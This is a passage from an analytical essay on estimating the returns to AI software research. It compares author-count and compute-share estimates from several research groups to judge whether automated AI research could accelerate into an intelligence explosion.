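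MIRI's catch-up estimate makes a similar distinction, using frontier efficiency as evidence about an intelligence explosion and catch-up efficiency as evidence about the spread of capabilities. This division is sensible for training, because AI researchers that improve themselves are always working at their own frontier and have no stronger model to distil from. Inference is an exception, because reducing the compute needed to run an existing AI researcher adds research labour immediately, even if the best ability in the field stays the same.

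### The estimate from counts of authors

Forethought's estimate and Eth and Davidson's both start from the r that Erdil and colleagues calculated for computer vision. Erdil and colleagues measured output by the nine-month halving time from Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation. They measured input by counting the people who wrote papers that OpenAlex, a database of research publications, labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Dividing the growth rate of output by that of input gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

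Erdil and colleagues also made a Bayesian estimate, starting with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowing it using data. The starting range had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. They then updated on the average rate of efficiency growth, their only observation of output, and got a median of 1.44 and an interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The result favours acceleration without ruling out a slowdown. They warn that there is too little data to check whether the equation itself fits.

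The interval is probably too narrow. It appears to treat the nine months as exact, although Erdil and Besiroglu's own interval ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, that range alone would give values of r from about 0.5 (13 / 25.4) to 3.7 (13 / 3.55).

Replacing the nine months with the AlexNet series' 16 months gives an r of about 0.8. Changing the output measure therefore moves the central estimate from above 1 to below 1 for the same field and author count. The 0.8 is approximate because the AlexNet series ends in 2019, while the author count runs to 2022.

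Epoch AI adds that r = 1 is not always an important threshold when the output is training efficiency, because it applies only if A is research per unit of compute. If running efficiency grew half as fast as training efficiency, a training-based r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If each doubling of training efficiency instead gave two doublings of research, as Forethought assumes, r would only have to exceed 0.5.

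### How much the halving time matters

The effect of the halving time also depends on how fast research input grows. The table uses the author count and a doubling time of 24 months, which is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

| Research input doubles every | r with a 16-month halving time | r with a 9-month halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months (authors) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 24 months (assumed) | 1.5 | 2.7 |

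If research input doubles every 24 months, progress accelerates under either measure, and the choice of measure affects only how quickly. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of A that takes one year, raising r from 1.5 to 2.7 shortens the infinite series of doublings from 6.3 years to about 2.3. If research input doubles every 13 months, or over any period between 9 and 16 months, the choice determines whether progress accelerates at all.

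### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought starts from the author-based estimate and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for vision | none | 1.4 |
| More capable systems do better research | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
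| The scale of available hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The last step assumes that software can improve tenfold ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Each tenfold improvement then lowers r by 0.17, and Forethought expects about three of them by 2030. It gives r a final median of 1.2 and spreads the probability evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

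The factor of 9/16 comes from replacing the nine-month halving time with the AlexNet series' 16 months. Forethought justifies this by arguing that growing hardware let researchers find the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they could not keep doing with a constant stock of chips. It argues that measuring progress at a fixed accuracy accounts for this. Without this adjustment, but with the same rule for the last step, the median would be 2.1 and the chance that r exceeds 1 would be 84%.

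The adjustment is probably in the right direction, but the ratio of the two halving times does not measure the effect of growing hardware. The studies used different networks and methods, and the wide interval around the nine-month estimate includes 16 months. The AlexNet series also follows smaller and smaller training runs rather than runs of a constant size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, another Forethought article, gives a closer comparison. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubled every 7 months as compute budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant budget. The ratio of those times is about 1.9, close to the 1.8 used here, so the size of the adjustment looks reasonable even though the two halving times are a poor basis for it.

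The doubling for better research matters just as much. Without it, the final median would be 0.6. Forethought also makes an estimate that considers only running cost, not gains in ability. It lowers the starting 1.4 to about 1 when converting from training to running, then raises it to between 1 and 2 for techniques such as distillation. But this estimate omits the last three adjustments in the table, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. Forethought's case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on the value of greater ability, which is one of the hardest quantities in the calculation to measure.

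Eth and Davidson reach a similar range by judgement. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI systems can do all AI research and that people do not intervene.

### Matching the researchers to the results

The input count should cover the people whose work produced the measured gain. This is especially difficult for catch-up efficiency, because methods that reach an old accuracy with less compute often use ideas that researchers developed while pursuing higher accuracy. Hernandez and Brown credit part of the 44-fold saving to residual connections, which became prominent through ResNet, a network built for high accuracy. A count that included only specialists in small, efficient networks would leave out ResNet's designers. The NanoGPT speedrun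 has the same problem, since more than half of its speedup came from ideas developed elsewhere.

Leaving people out changes the estimate of r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those of the people counted. Eth and Davidson explain this for research on computer chips, which benefits from work in other fields. Leaving those fields out makes the estimate too high if they grew faster than chip research, and too low if they grew more slowly.

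Suppose the number of specialists in efficient networks doubled every 12 months, while the wider field that supplied their ideas doubled every 24 months. With a 16-month halving time, r is 0.75 if we count only the specialists and 1.5 if we count the wider field. Whom we count can therefore matter as much as whether we use a halving time of 16 or 9 months.

Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts often grow fastest when a field is new, because they start from a low base. Their own count may have this problem. It doubles every 13 months, which over ten years is a nearly 600-fold increase in authors. Many of those authors probably worked on other approaches to computer vision before moving to deep learning, so the count may exaggerate the growth in research effort. If effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, the true r is higher than 1.4.

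In their call for experiments, Ho and Whitfill see a similar problem with language models. They tried counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. They also tried an input based on OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r.

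A better count of people would not solve a more basic problem. Erdil and colleagues found that input data often explain progress no better than an equation in which research effort has no effect. For vision, they have only one average rate of progress, so they can't test whether their author count explains progress better than that equation.

### Compute as a research input

Author counts also leave out the computers that researchers use for experiments. If some of the progress came from growing compute, crediting all of it to people makes r too high for a scenario in which only the number of AI researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by writing research input as a combination of compute K and labour L:

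I = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the share of research input that comes from compute. With K constant, doubling labour multiplies I by only 2^(1−ε), so the return on labour alone is (1 − ε) × r. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two-thirds, based on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on compute. The return on labour alone is then about a third of r, which is below 1 for all of their estimates.

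Forethought reduces its estimate by only a quarter to adjust for the same problem. Using Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction instead would lower Forethought's final median from 1.2 to about 0.5, a larger change than replacing the nine-month halving time with 16 months.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the role of compute in image classification directly. Their output measure is neither catch-up efficiency nor fixed-budget progress. It is the gain in accuracy over the models that papers of the time used as baselines, on a log-odds scale:

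progress = ln(P / P₀) + ln((1 − P₀) / (1 − P))

P is the new model's accuracy and P₀ is the typical baseline's. A rise from 80% to 82% counts as 0.025 + 0.105 = 0.13. A given gain counts the same whether it came from a better method or a larger training run, and the model's compute enters separately as an input. A therefore represents the level of performance here, not how efficiently a team reached it.

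Across 96 ImageNet models, a 1% increase in compute was associated with 0.11% to 0.14% faster progress, and a 1% increase in human capital, a measure of the research team's skill, with 0.25% to 0.35% faster progress. Doubling both would speed up progress by about 28% to 40%. The ratio of the two effects implies a compute share of around 30%, less than half of Ho and Whitfill's figure.

Besiroglu and colleagues do not estimate r. Estimating it would require β, which measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. Their main equation uses a separate constant for each year, and this constant combines the effect of A with everything else that changed from year to year.

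Their compute share can still be applied to the author-based values of r. The table also includes the 50% share that Forethought uses elsewhere in its model, although Forethought does not reduce r in this way.

| Compute's share of research input | r with a 9-month halving time | r with a 16-month halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% (Forethought) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
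| 67% (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These values assume that compute for experiments grew as fast as the number of authors. If it grew faster, the values should be even lower. The 30% share is also an uncertain measure of experiments, because Besiroglu and colleagues recorded only the compute used to train each published model, not the compute used for failed runs and smaller tests.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of A let a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, effective compute would grow as fast as A. The correction would then disappear, and r would return to its full value. Catch-up efficiency in training is directly relevant because it measures how quickly the compute needed for an experiment at a level of ability already reached falls.

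Whether it helps that experiments need less compute depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that once the best systems are far larger than GPT-3, researchers may learn little from tests on models the size of GPT-3. But small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs hasn't risen much even as compute has grown, because the largest runs have grown too. If those experiments matter most, growing compute explains less of past progress than the growth in total compute suggests.

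These replies support a smaller reduction than Ho and Whitfill's, but they don't show that Forethought's reduction of a quarter is enough. There is evidence that many methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. A laboratory with limited compute could miss those methods, so such a mild correction is hard to justify.

### Other errors in r

Several other problems could make the estimate too high or too low:

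- **Diminishing returns make it too high.** Past progress came when easier improvements were still available. Forethought allows for this, but its result depends on a guess that software is somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten from its limits. If the limits are further away than it assumes, r should fall more slowly.
- **Improvements after training make it too low.** Vision estimates leave out gains from fine-tuning, prompting and software tools around a model. Forethought's factor for these is 1.45, while Eth and Davidson allow up to 2 for a similar group of improvements. However, such gains may run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves.
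- **Missing first-time gains make it too low.** Multiplying the 44-fold saving by the factor of 100 that Hernandez and Brown suggest for these gains would shorten the halving time to about 7 months and raise the author-based r from 0.8 to 1.9. But some of that saving came from research before 2012, so adding it to the later seven years exaggerates the rate.

The equation may also fail at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it has no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the equation, enough AI researchers would make almost unlimited progress at once. Real researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Even a correct value of r would therefore not give a reliable date for each doubling.

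### Better evidence

The most useful new series on running costs would track the compute needed to run a system at a fixed ability. The most useful one on gains in ability would compare methods from different years at the same training budget, for several budgets. Both series would need a count of research inputs that covers the wider field and the compute used for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further analysis of published results. They propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and seeing how much each group improves its algorithms, which would help settle how far compute limits research. They also suggest testing whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data.

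A study could start with ImageNet and give many teams different compute budgets at little cost. Matching AlexNet at EfficientNet-b0's efficiency takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOPs, or roughly 80 seconds on one A100 at 25% utilisation. The study would miss any method that helps only in much larger runs, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations have enough compute to test those.
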